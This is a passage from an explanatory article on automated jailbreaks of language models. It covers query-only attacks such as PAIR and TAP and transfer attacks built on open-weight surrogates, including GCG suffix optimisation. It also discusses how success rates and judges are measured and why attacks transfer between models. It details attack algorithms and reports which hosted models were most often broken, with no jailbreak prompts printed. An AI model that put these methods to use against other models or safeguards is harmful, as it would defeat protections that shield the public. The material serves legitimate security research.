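# Automated jailbreaks by query alone, and whether open-weight surrogates still help attackers

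## What is a query-only jailbreak?

Companies that run chatbots train the underlying language models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for a bomb or a fake news story meant to cause panic. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is the user who sends the prompt. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which the attacker subverts the goals set by an application's prompt rather than the content policy of the model's creator.

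Ordinary users found the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. In an automated attack, a program produces a candidate prompt, sends it to the target model (the model under attack), checks the reply and tries again. A query-only attack guides this search using only what the target returns, because the attacker has no copy of the target and no stand-in for it.

### What an outsider can see of a hosted model

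A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it in private and inspect its computations, including the gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders send the model text through a website or a programming interface (API) and receive a response.

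Attackers usually get text back, and some interfaces also return log probabilities. A model generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before generating each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the log probability is the logarithm of that number. When Sitawarin and colleagues compared interfaces in early 2024, OpenAI's chat API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, one of Cohere's APIs returned them for the whole vocabulary, and Anthropic's returned none.

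Sometimes an attacker learns little more than that a request failed. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, lists three ways this can happen. The model may write a refusal as ordinary text. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or replies, may stop the response, and the API then returns a refusal flag with a policy category. Or the input may fail a validation check and produce an error code. A written refusal gives the attacker some text to work with, while the other two outcomes give roughly one bit of information, whether the request was allowed or blocked.

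Older research on fooling image classifiers has names for these situations. NIST calls an attack score-based if it uses the model's confidence scores and decision-based if it uses only the final label. The terms are less settled for language models. Most papers divide attacks into white-box, which use the model's internals, and black-box, which use only inputs and outputs, but they disagree about where log probabilities belong. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that use output probabilities as white-box, on the grounds that they involve partial internal access. NIST treats log probabilities as a richer form of query access, which is more practical for hosted models. An attacker who reads numbers that the API gives every customer has no inside access, so the attack is still query-only.

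### Surrogate, attacker model, judge

Most automated attacks involve at least one model besides the target, and much confusion comes from not asking what that model is for.

A surrogate is an open-weight model that an attacker uses in place of the hosted target. The attacker develops a prompt on the surrogate, where gradients are available, and hopes that it also works on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it succeeds only to the extent that the two models share a weakness.

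An attacker model reads the harmful request, the earlier attempts and the target's replies, then writes a prompt with new wording. It has to write well, but it doesn't have to resemble the target.

A judge classifies the target's reply as a successful or failed jailbreak. The judge can be a language model, a smaller classifier, a list of refusal phrases or a person.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called PAIR. Its attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, whose weights are public, and its targets included GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, whose weights are not. PAIR is still query-only, because Mixtral served as the attacker model and not as a surrogate. Mixtral wrote prompts and used the target's answers to decide what to write next. PAIR did not attack Mixtral, compute its gradients or assume that a prompt that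 jailbroke Mixtral would also jailbreak GPT-4. Open weights can make an attacker model cheaper or less likely to refuse the job, but PAIR does not need them. The paper also ran it with GPT-3.5, a hosted model, as the attacker, which would be impossible for an attack that needs gradients from a surrogate.

Authors do not always use the label this way. The abstract of *PAL* calls the method the first optimisation-based attack on language models "in a black-box query-only setting", then says that it relies on a surrogate model. These statements are consistent if "query-only" describes access to the target, since the attackers never saw inside GPT-3.5-Turbo. But *PAL* is a hybrid attack, because it used gradients from an open model to generate candidates and queried the target only to choose among them. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lists *PAL* among the transfer-based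 attacks, apart from methods such as PAIR that refine a prompt using the target's own replies. An abstract may not make clear whether open weights mattered, so a reader who wants to know has to check the algorithm.

### Success per attempt and success within a budget

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Despite the name it is usually not a share of attacks. It is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out for n requests and at most K responses to each:

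ASR = (number of requests with at least one response judged successful within K) / n

The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may send to the target, per request or for a whole attack. In its standard setting, PAIR runs 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds each, so it sends at most 90 queries per request. The budget excludes calls to the attacker model and the judge, and any computation on a surrogate, which is one reason it is hard to compare query-only and transfer attacks fairly.

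An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on K, the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p = 0.001, then without a better prompt or a weaker model, the chance of success rises from 0.1% with one attempt to about 9% with 90 and about 63% with 1,000.

Real attacks depart from the formula in two ways. An attacker model learns from its failures, so its attempts are not independent. Requests also differ in difficulty, so an average p can mislead. Suppose half the requests have a success chance of 0.002 per try and the other half have none. The average is again 0.001, but the expected ASR is 43% after 1,000 tries and can never exceed 50%.

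Published comparisons have mixed up the two kinds of rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which one method scored 89% and another 31% against the same Llama 2 model. The first method drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second ran a long optimisation and then drew a single response. If a request succeeded 1% of the time, 392 draws would yield at least one success 98% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them cannot show which attack is better.

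Average queries per success, another common figure, can mislead because it leaves out the failures. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR broke GPT-4 on 48% of the requests and Claude Instant 1.2 on 3%. Yet PAIR averaged 23.7 queries per success against GPT-4 and 13.7 against Claude Instant, which makes Claude Instant look like the easier target.

The requests mostly come from a few public lists. AdvBench has 520 harmful behaviours and was the most reused dataset in the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 behaviours and a standard framework for comparing attacks and defences. JailbreakBench includes 100 behaviours, ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. Chouldechova and colleagues found that another set, of 160 supposedly harmful requests, included questions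 about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without having been jailbroken.

### How judges err

Even with the requests and the budget fixed, a study needs a way to decide which replies count as successes. Some studies use keyword matching, which takes the least compute and counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Other studies use a trained classifier or have a language model grade the reply against written criteria. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of such criteria, scores a refusal as zero and rates any other reply on how specific and convincing it is.

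Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. The table shows their figures, averaged over the three models, for four of the attacks and for the unmodified requests. The low-resource-language attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction, and PAP rewrites it using persuasion techniques.

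| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranks best in the first column and worst in the last. The models' replies explain most of this difference. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request either.

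That is strong evidence against keyword matching, but weaker evidence that the true figure is 2.7%, because nobody has checked this Qwen3 judge against human labels. Differences in strictness alone also can't explain why the judges disagree, since DeepInception scores 0% with the trained classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3.

Studies with human labels give some indication of how often evaluators are wrong. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six evaluators on 400 labelled replies. The most accurate, JADES, breaks the request into sub-questions and scores each. It matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. The StrongREJECT criteria matched the labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES had some advantage because its developers built that dataset, but it also came first on the other set Mu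 tried. That second set contains only replies of doubtful value, with no refusals, and judges can do very badly on it. *JailMeter* (2026) found that on the same replies, the judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark caught 98.63% of the real successes, but its precision was 29.09%, meaning that roughly seven in ten of the jailbreaks it reported were not jailbreaks. It tended to accept any reply that sounded willing.

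Errors of this kind distort comparisons between models as well as absolute numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for a single attempt per request. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, then on average

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two models with the same α will get different scores whenever the judge is more accurate on one model's style than on the other's. Wan and colleagues saw something close to this when they gave eight evaluators the same outputs from one attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their human labels gave the two models similar scores, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals to requests about bombs and weapons. HarmBench's classifier instead scored Llama 2 higher, at 4.4%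 to Llama 3's 1.9%.

Query-only attacks are especially prone to false positives because they make many attempts and stop at the first apparent success. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. If its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts per request produce a reported ASR of about 39.5% even when no jailbreak succeeds. Real judges' mistakes are not independent. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, which wrongly accepted 7% of the failures in a hand-labelled sample of 100. If those mistakes were independent, nearly every request would have produced a false success within PAIR's 90 queries. But PAIR scored 0% on 100 requests against Claude 2.1, so Llama Guard accepted none of up to 9,000 replies. Presumably flat refusals are easy to recognise, and the mistakes cluster on replies that ramble or half comply.

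Repetition can also expose real failures. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 once, unaltered, all three scoring methods gave 0%. When they sent each request 100 times, keyword matching gave 100%, the trained classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Half of the keyword figure may be noise, but a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the same request every time.

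An attacker can jailbreak some hosted models with queries alone. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini-Pro, both hosted models of its day, using at most 90 queries per request and no surrogate. Its judge, Llama Guard, was more likely to miss a jailbreak than to report a false one, and it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in the labelled sample. Researchers still develop attacks on open-weight models and transfer them to closed ones, and NIST lists open weights as a feasible route into systems that offer only an API. What does a surrogate add if an attack can succeed with queries alone?

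## How does an attack built on an open-weight model carry over to a closed one?

A surrogate mainly gives an attacker gradients, which a hosted model doesn't return. The best-known attack that uses them is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish.

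### How GCG finds a suffix

The search needs a number to improve. GCG gets one by fixing a target phrase, an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, and measuring how likely the surrogate is to begin its reply that way:

loss = −log p(target phrase | request + suffix)

Here p is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the ones before it. The loss is 6.9 if the surrogate gives the phrase a probability of 0.001, and 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The idea is that a model that has started to agree will usually go on to comply.

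Zou and colleagues chose this phrase over a complete harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the model may favour a different one. A single word of agreement would be too easy a target, since a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless.

The suffix in their experiments was 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 10^90 such strings. Even changing one token at a time leaves 640,000 possible swaps at every step. GCG narrows these down as follows:

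1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much putting that token there would lower the loss.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random and runs the surrogate on each one to get the actual loss.
4. It adopts the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

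Step 3 is needed because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is not a small change. A run of 500 iterations tests 256,000 prompts without sending any of them to the hosted target, whereas PAIR sends every candidate to the target.

An older method called AutoPrompt is nearly the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of tests per step, GCG got the open model Vicuna 7B to produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

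### Universal suffixes and the 2023 results

A suffix found this way is fitted to one request and one model. To get a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and looked for a single suffix that lowered the total. They started with one request and added each new one only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The same method extends to several models. If the models split text into the same tokens, the attacker can add their gradients together too.

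Suffixes worked very well on the models they were optimised on. One succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B, and another succeeded on 84 of 100 to Llama 2 7B. To attack closed models, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes with 388 new requests on five hosted models.

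| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, so it is not comparable with the rows above it. The fourth suffix is the other three joined together. PaLM 2 also gave eight replies per prompt, so the attack had up to 32 chances on each request. The paper gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4: 46.9% in the table, 53.6% in the overview of results, and "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together in the introduction.

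Still, the result was striking in 2023 because an attacker could do all the searching in private and then jailbreak GPT-3.5 on nearly half of the requests with one query each.

Even early on, though, transfer was unreliable. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate a great deal against Claude 1 but lowered it slightly against GPT-4. In one run, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, even though the loss on the open models never went back up. The later steps were fitting the suffix to quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco that the closed models didn't share.

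### What later work found

These suffixes worked far less often on newer models than on GPT-3.5. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports GCG success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

Better optimisers haven't much changed how well these attacks carry over. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a successor to GCG whose universal suffix, also built on Vicuna, had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also beat GCG on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but its success rates on those three models were low.

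*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.33% of requests against GPT-4.1 and on none against GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 figure is about twice the GPT-4o figure in *CASCADE*, so the results don't show a steady decline with each release. Different test sets and judges could easily account for the difference between the two papers.

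GCG suffixes that work on the surrogate can still usually fail outside its model family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found this for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The study measured transfer only for attacks that had worked on the surrogate, Qwen3-4B, so its low transfer rates can't be explained by failure on the surrogate. About 25–36% of attempts succeeded on most other Qwen models, but fewer than 2% did on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception at 7.7%, and only for universal suffixes.

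### Strings and strategies

GCG produces a particular string of tokens. Other attacks produce a story, an argument, or a conversation in which the harmful request seems to belong. An attacker can build these on a surrogate too, and they transfer much better than GCG's strings.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*. They ran seven attacks on Qwen3-8B, then tested the successful prompts on two closed reasoning models. The table shows five of the seven attacks. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, H-CoT gives the model fabricated reasoning steps, and AGR is the paper's own method.

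| Attack | Qwen3-8B (surrogate) | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| AutoDAN | 43.3% | 16.0% | 14.7% |
| PAIR | 32.0% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| H-CoT | 90.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| AGR | 96.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The gap between 2.0% and 64.0% overstates the difference in transfer, because GCG was already weak on Qwen3-8B. A fairer measure is the share of each attack's successes that carried over to the closed model, assuming all the percentages refer to the same set of requests. On o4-mini, that share was about 9% for GCG and 67% for AGR. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 13% for GCG, 74% for AGR and 85% for PAIR. GCG's success rates on the two closed models fit only three and four successes out of 150 requests, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

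PAIR is normally a query-only attack, but in this experiment it was a transfer attack. Its attacker model refined prompts against Qwen3-8B, without any replies from Gemini. The prompts that worked on Qwen usually worked on Gemini too.

AGR does use the surrogate's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues noticed that when a jailbreak succeeded, Qwen3-8B gave relatively little attention to the harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in its own reasoning. They trained a small program to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, with GPT-4 doing the rewriting, and rewarded the program for shifting attention in that direction. An attacker can't read attention weights from a hosted model, so having an open-weight surrogate is useful here.

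When Lin and colleagues replaced the attention reward with a score from a GPT-4 judge, which needs only the model's reply, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 96% to 88%. That suggests most of the attack's strength comes from the rewriting rather than from access to the weights. They did not report how well prompts from the judge-only version transfer to closed models, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contribute to transfer.

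The attacks in the table differ in many ways besides readability, whereas Lian and colleagues varied one part of a single method. Their attack also searches for a suffix on an open model, but it requires the suffix to read naturally and accepts many kinds of agreeing reply instead of one fixed phrase. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded on 1.67% of requests when the search extended the suffix one token at a time, 18.67% with four tokens at a time, and 16.00% with eight. They argue that a group of tokens can carry meaning that transfers to another model.

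This is plausible, but readability alone is not enough. In the same tests, human-written jailbreaks and PAP's persuasive rewrites were readable, yet both scored 0% on GPT-5.

Some of the failures may be due to content filters rather than the model. Lian and colleagues reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own filters. They say that in many cases the model had begun a harmful reply when a filter caught it. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter. If so, GPT-5 may never have written anything. The final success rate doesn't show whether an attack failed at the filter, the model, or both.

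### Which closed models resist

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tested transfer from one surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to a range of open and closed models. They started from readable jailbreak prompts, written by a model that they had fine-tuned for the purpose. They then optimised the prompts' embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens inside the surrogate. The objective resembles GCG's but uses both sides of the decision:

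score = average log p(answering phrases) − average log p(refusing phrases)

A hosted model accepts text, not vectors, so an attacker has to convert the optimised embeddings back into words before sending them. On average, this conversion cut the success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average transfer rate in the main comparison, 20.8%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 29.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36.2%. The six open models ranged from 41.2% to 60.6%. Attacks did not always transfer better to models related to the surrogate. The rate was 41.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the surrogate's family, and 56.3% for the unrelated Yi-6B.

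These rates are much higher than GCG's, but they don't measure the surrogate's contribution alone, because the starting prompts were already jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unoptimised prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time, about half the 41.2% success rate after optimisation on Qwen.

*JailBound* suggests filters around the API, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on closed models. Wu and colleagues say their experiments don't distinguish among these explanations.

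An attack can also use an open model as a surrogate without using its weights. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues evolved fake conversations in which earlier turns make the harmful request look like a natural continuation. An attacker model wrote each conversation, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B replied, and a judge scored the reply from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). High-scoring conversations were more likely to serve as examples for the next round. The search used only text inputs and outputs, so it would have run just as well against a hosted model, apart from the cost and the risk of getting caught.

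They took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B and sent them, word for word, to five closed models.

| Closed model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

These percentages cover only attacks that had already worked on the surrogate, so they will look high next to an ordinary attack success rate, which also counts requests the attacker never managed to break on the surrogate. They are also imprecise because there were only 40 attacks, and the 70% for GPT-5 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 82%. gpt-oss-120B was both the surrogate and the judge, and no human checked its scores, so the search may have favoured conversations that this judge overrates.

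Even so, the 70% success rate on GPT-5 is strong evidence that some attacks still transfer to recent models. Token strings largely no longer transfer, and GCG, which optimizes them, got 0% on the same model.

Anthropic's models were the hardest targets in both studies, but the results for OpenAI's models differed. GPT-4.1 resisted *JailBound* better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, while GPT-5 was no harder than Gemini 3 Flash for *ContextualJailbreak*. One possible reason is that OpenAI also developed gpt-oss-120B, so that surrogate may have more in common with GPT-5 than Qwen has with GPT-4.1. This can't fully explain the difference, because the conversations worked equally well on Google's model.

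Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that Anthropic trains its models differently in some important way. They may be right, but they queried every closed model through its API, where filters and hidden instructions could also affect the reply. Wu and colleagues don't pick a cause, a position that seems better supported.

### Why anything transfers

It is surprising that attacks built on an open-weight model work at all on a closed one, because the search for them used no replies from the closed model and the companies trained their models separately.

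Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied jailbreak transfer using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and drew ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. They define a prompt's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest score.

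They also needed to measure how alike two models are. Comparing their internal vectors directly makes little sense, since the vectors can have different lengths and the axes have no shared meaning. Instead, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its hidden state, the vector it had computed by a point about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt they found the 100 others with the closest vectors. Each model therefore has a list of neighbouring pairs, and the similarity of two models is

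similarity = pairs on both lists / pairs on either list

Two models score highly if they group the same prompts together. The prompts are harmless, so the score shouldn't just reflect whether both models refuse the same requests.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicts success on the second. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance.

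Prediction was better for pairs of more similar models. Attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair showed poor transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A high AUROC can help an attacker choose which prompts to try first, but it doesn't mean that many jailbreaks will transfer. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 prompts break the second model, and they are the ten strongest on the first. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, while the success rate is 0.1%.

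#### Making two models more alike

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as overlapping training data. To test this, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike and checked whether transfer improved. They trained one model, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse.

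They did this for three student-teacher pairs, each with models from different families. When Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three cases, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. GCG suffixes optimised on the trained student also transferred better than those optimised on the student before this training.

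This is the best evidence that the similarity itself matters, although copying a teacher's answers also changes other things about a student, including its style. It also fits a 2023 guess by Zou and colleagues that suffixes developed on Vicuna may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

#### What a suffix does inside a model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied gibberish suffixes in particular. Earlier research had found that many models have a refusal direction, which is the average internal activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

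Ball and colleagues made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models and measured how far each suffix moved a prompt away from refusal:

push = (activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when the activation points the same way as the refusal direction. In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests other than the one they were made for. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in topic between the original request and the new one had little effect.

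This helps to explain universal suffixes, since a string that weakens refusal in general doesn't need to relate to the request. It may also explain some transfer between models, but the evidence for that is weaker because Ball and colleagues examined only one pair. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse, and push predicted success only from Llama to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama to find a pattern.

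*ContextualJailbreak* shows the same asymmetry with readable attacks. Conversations evolved on gpt-oss-120B scored at least 4 on Qwen3 8B in 70% of cases, but conversations evolved on Qwen3 8B scored that high on gpt-oss-120B in only 2%. An attack that beats a well-defended model often beats a weaker one, but the reverse is rare. Angell and colleagues' main analysis can't show this because it averages the two directions for each pair of models.

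The evidence is also somewhat mixed on whether prompts that are stronger on the surrogate transfer better. In Angell and colleagues' data, they are more likely to work on the target. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of their search, one that preferred stable attacks and one that preferred attacks whose score changed sharply with small edits. The first did better on the surrogate, but the second transferred better to every target.

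The likely difference is that Angell and colleagues mostly compared prompts from a fixed list that nobody had tailored to the surrogate. If such a prompt works well on one model, it probably exploits a weakness that others share. Optimizing heavily against a single model can produce prompts that also exploit that model's quirks, as GCG did in the second half of its run.

#### What this says about closed models

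All of Angell and colleagues' targets had open weights. Their similarity score requires hidden states, which hosted models don't return, so an outsider can't calculate how similar Claude is to Qwen and use that to predict a transfer rate. Outsiders also can't check whether similarity still predicts transfer for closed models, which may be larger than any of the 20 models and may have had different safety training.

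The study also tested models without the safeguard classifiers that may protect a hosted model. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers because, they argue, training a model to refuse more firmly won't fix a weakness in how it represents text. A provider that uses them could block most transferred attacks even if its model is very similar to the surrogate.

So the low rates on Claude could mean that its representations differ from those of the surrogates, that Anthropic trained it to refuse more reliably, or that something outside the model caught the prompts. The attacker can't tell in advance and has to send the prompt to find out.

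## How does an attacker model refine a prompt, in a loop or in a tree?

A refusal uses up a query but also gives the attacker information. The reply might contain an objection to one phrase, or an answer to a harmless version of the question. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses this information to refine the prompt.

### PAIR's loop

At the start, the attacker model receives the harmful request, a description of its task and a few examples. Each round then has four steps:

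1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge classifies the reply as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

The target never receives this history, because each candidate prompt starts a new conversation.

Before each new prompt, the attacker model also writes a short assessment of the previous one. Chao and colleagues included this step because models often do better when they write out their reasoning. PAIR's success rate against the open model Vicuna 13B fell from 93% to 87% without this step, and to 76% without the examples. The six-point drop may be noise, because the full method scored 88% against the same model elsewhere in the paper.

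The choice of attacker model made a larger difference. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that open models are easier to hold to the output format the program needs.

### Many short conversations

An attacker model can keep refining an approach that doesn't work. PAIR therefore runs several separate conversations, called streams, and limits the number of rounds in each. Each round sends one prompt to the target, so 30 streams of three rounds use at most 90 queries. The search stops at the first success, and successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 33 against GPT-3.5.

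Chao and colleagues chose many short streams after trying longer ones. In streams of up to 12 rounds against Vicuna, the first two rounds were the most likely to produce a jailbreak, and later rounds added less and less. With more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker model kept repeating itself.

In the first round, the attacker model has not yet seen any reply, so a success comes from its instructions and the number of streams rather than from refinement. But Vicuna is an easy target, and feedback could matter more against a model that refuses all the first drafts.

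PAIR succeeded on 51% of requests against GPT-3.5 and about as many against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 7B. The Llama result shows that PAIR can fail badly against a small open model if the developer has trained the model to refuse firmly.

### TAP turns the loop into a tree

PAIR's streams share no information, and a stream that has nearly succeeded gets the same three rounds as a hopeless one. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which directs more queries to the more promising prompts.

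TAP starts from the harmful request and grows a tree. Each node holds one prompt and the conversation that led to it, and the leaves are the newest prompts. A round works like this:

1. For every leaf, the attacker model writes several new versions. The number of versions is the branching factor.
2. A judge model deletes any version that has drifted off topic, meaning that it no longer asks for the same information as the original request.
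3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If there are more leaves than the tree's maximum width, the program keeps the ones with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

PAIR is the special case with one new version per leaf and no deletions.

Step 2 saves target queries because it happens before the target receives anything, but every check requires a call to the judge, which was GPT-4 in the main experiments. Mehrotra and colleagues put the total cost at under $3 per harmful request for each of six hosted models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

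#### The largest number of queries

The worst case for the attacker is that no prompt drifts off topic and none succeeds. Take a tree with a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3, which means three rounds:

- In round 1, the original request produces 3 prompts. All of them fit within the width of 4, so TAP keeps them.
- In round 2, those 3 leaves produce 9 prompts. TAP sends all 9 and keeps the best 4.
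- In round 3, the 4 leaves produce 12 prompts.

The total is 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 target queries. For branching factor b, width w and depth d, the general formula is

maximum target queries = b × [min(1, w) + min(b, w) + min(b², w) + … + min(bᵈ⁻¹, w)]

The paper's appendix prints this sum with one extra term, which would count a fourth round in the example.

Mehrotra and colleagues used a branching factor of 4 and set both the width and the depth to 10. That allows up to 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, or 340 in all. TAP usually stopped long before reaching that limit.

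#### What the tree achieved

The main comparison ran both methods on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives success rates and the average number of target queries for six of the nine targets.

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
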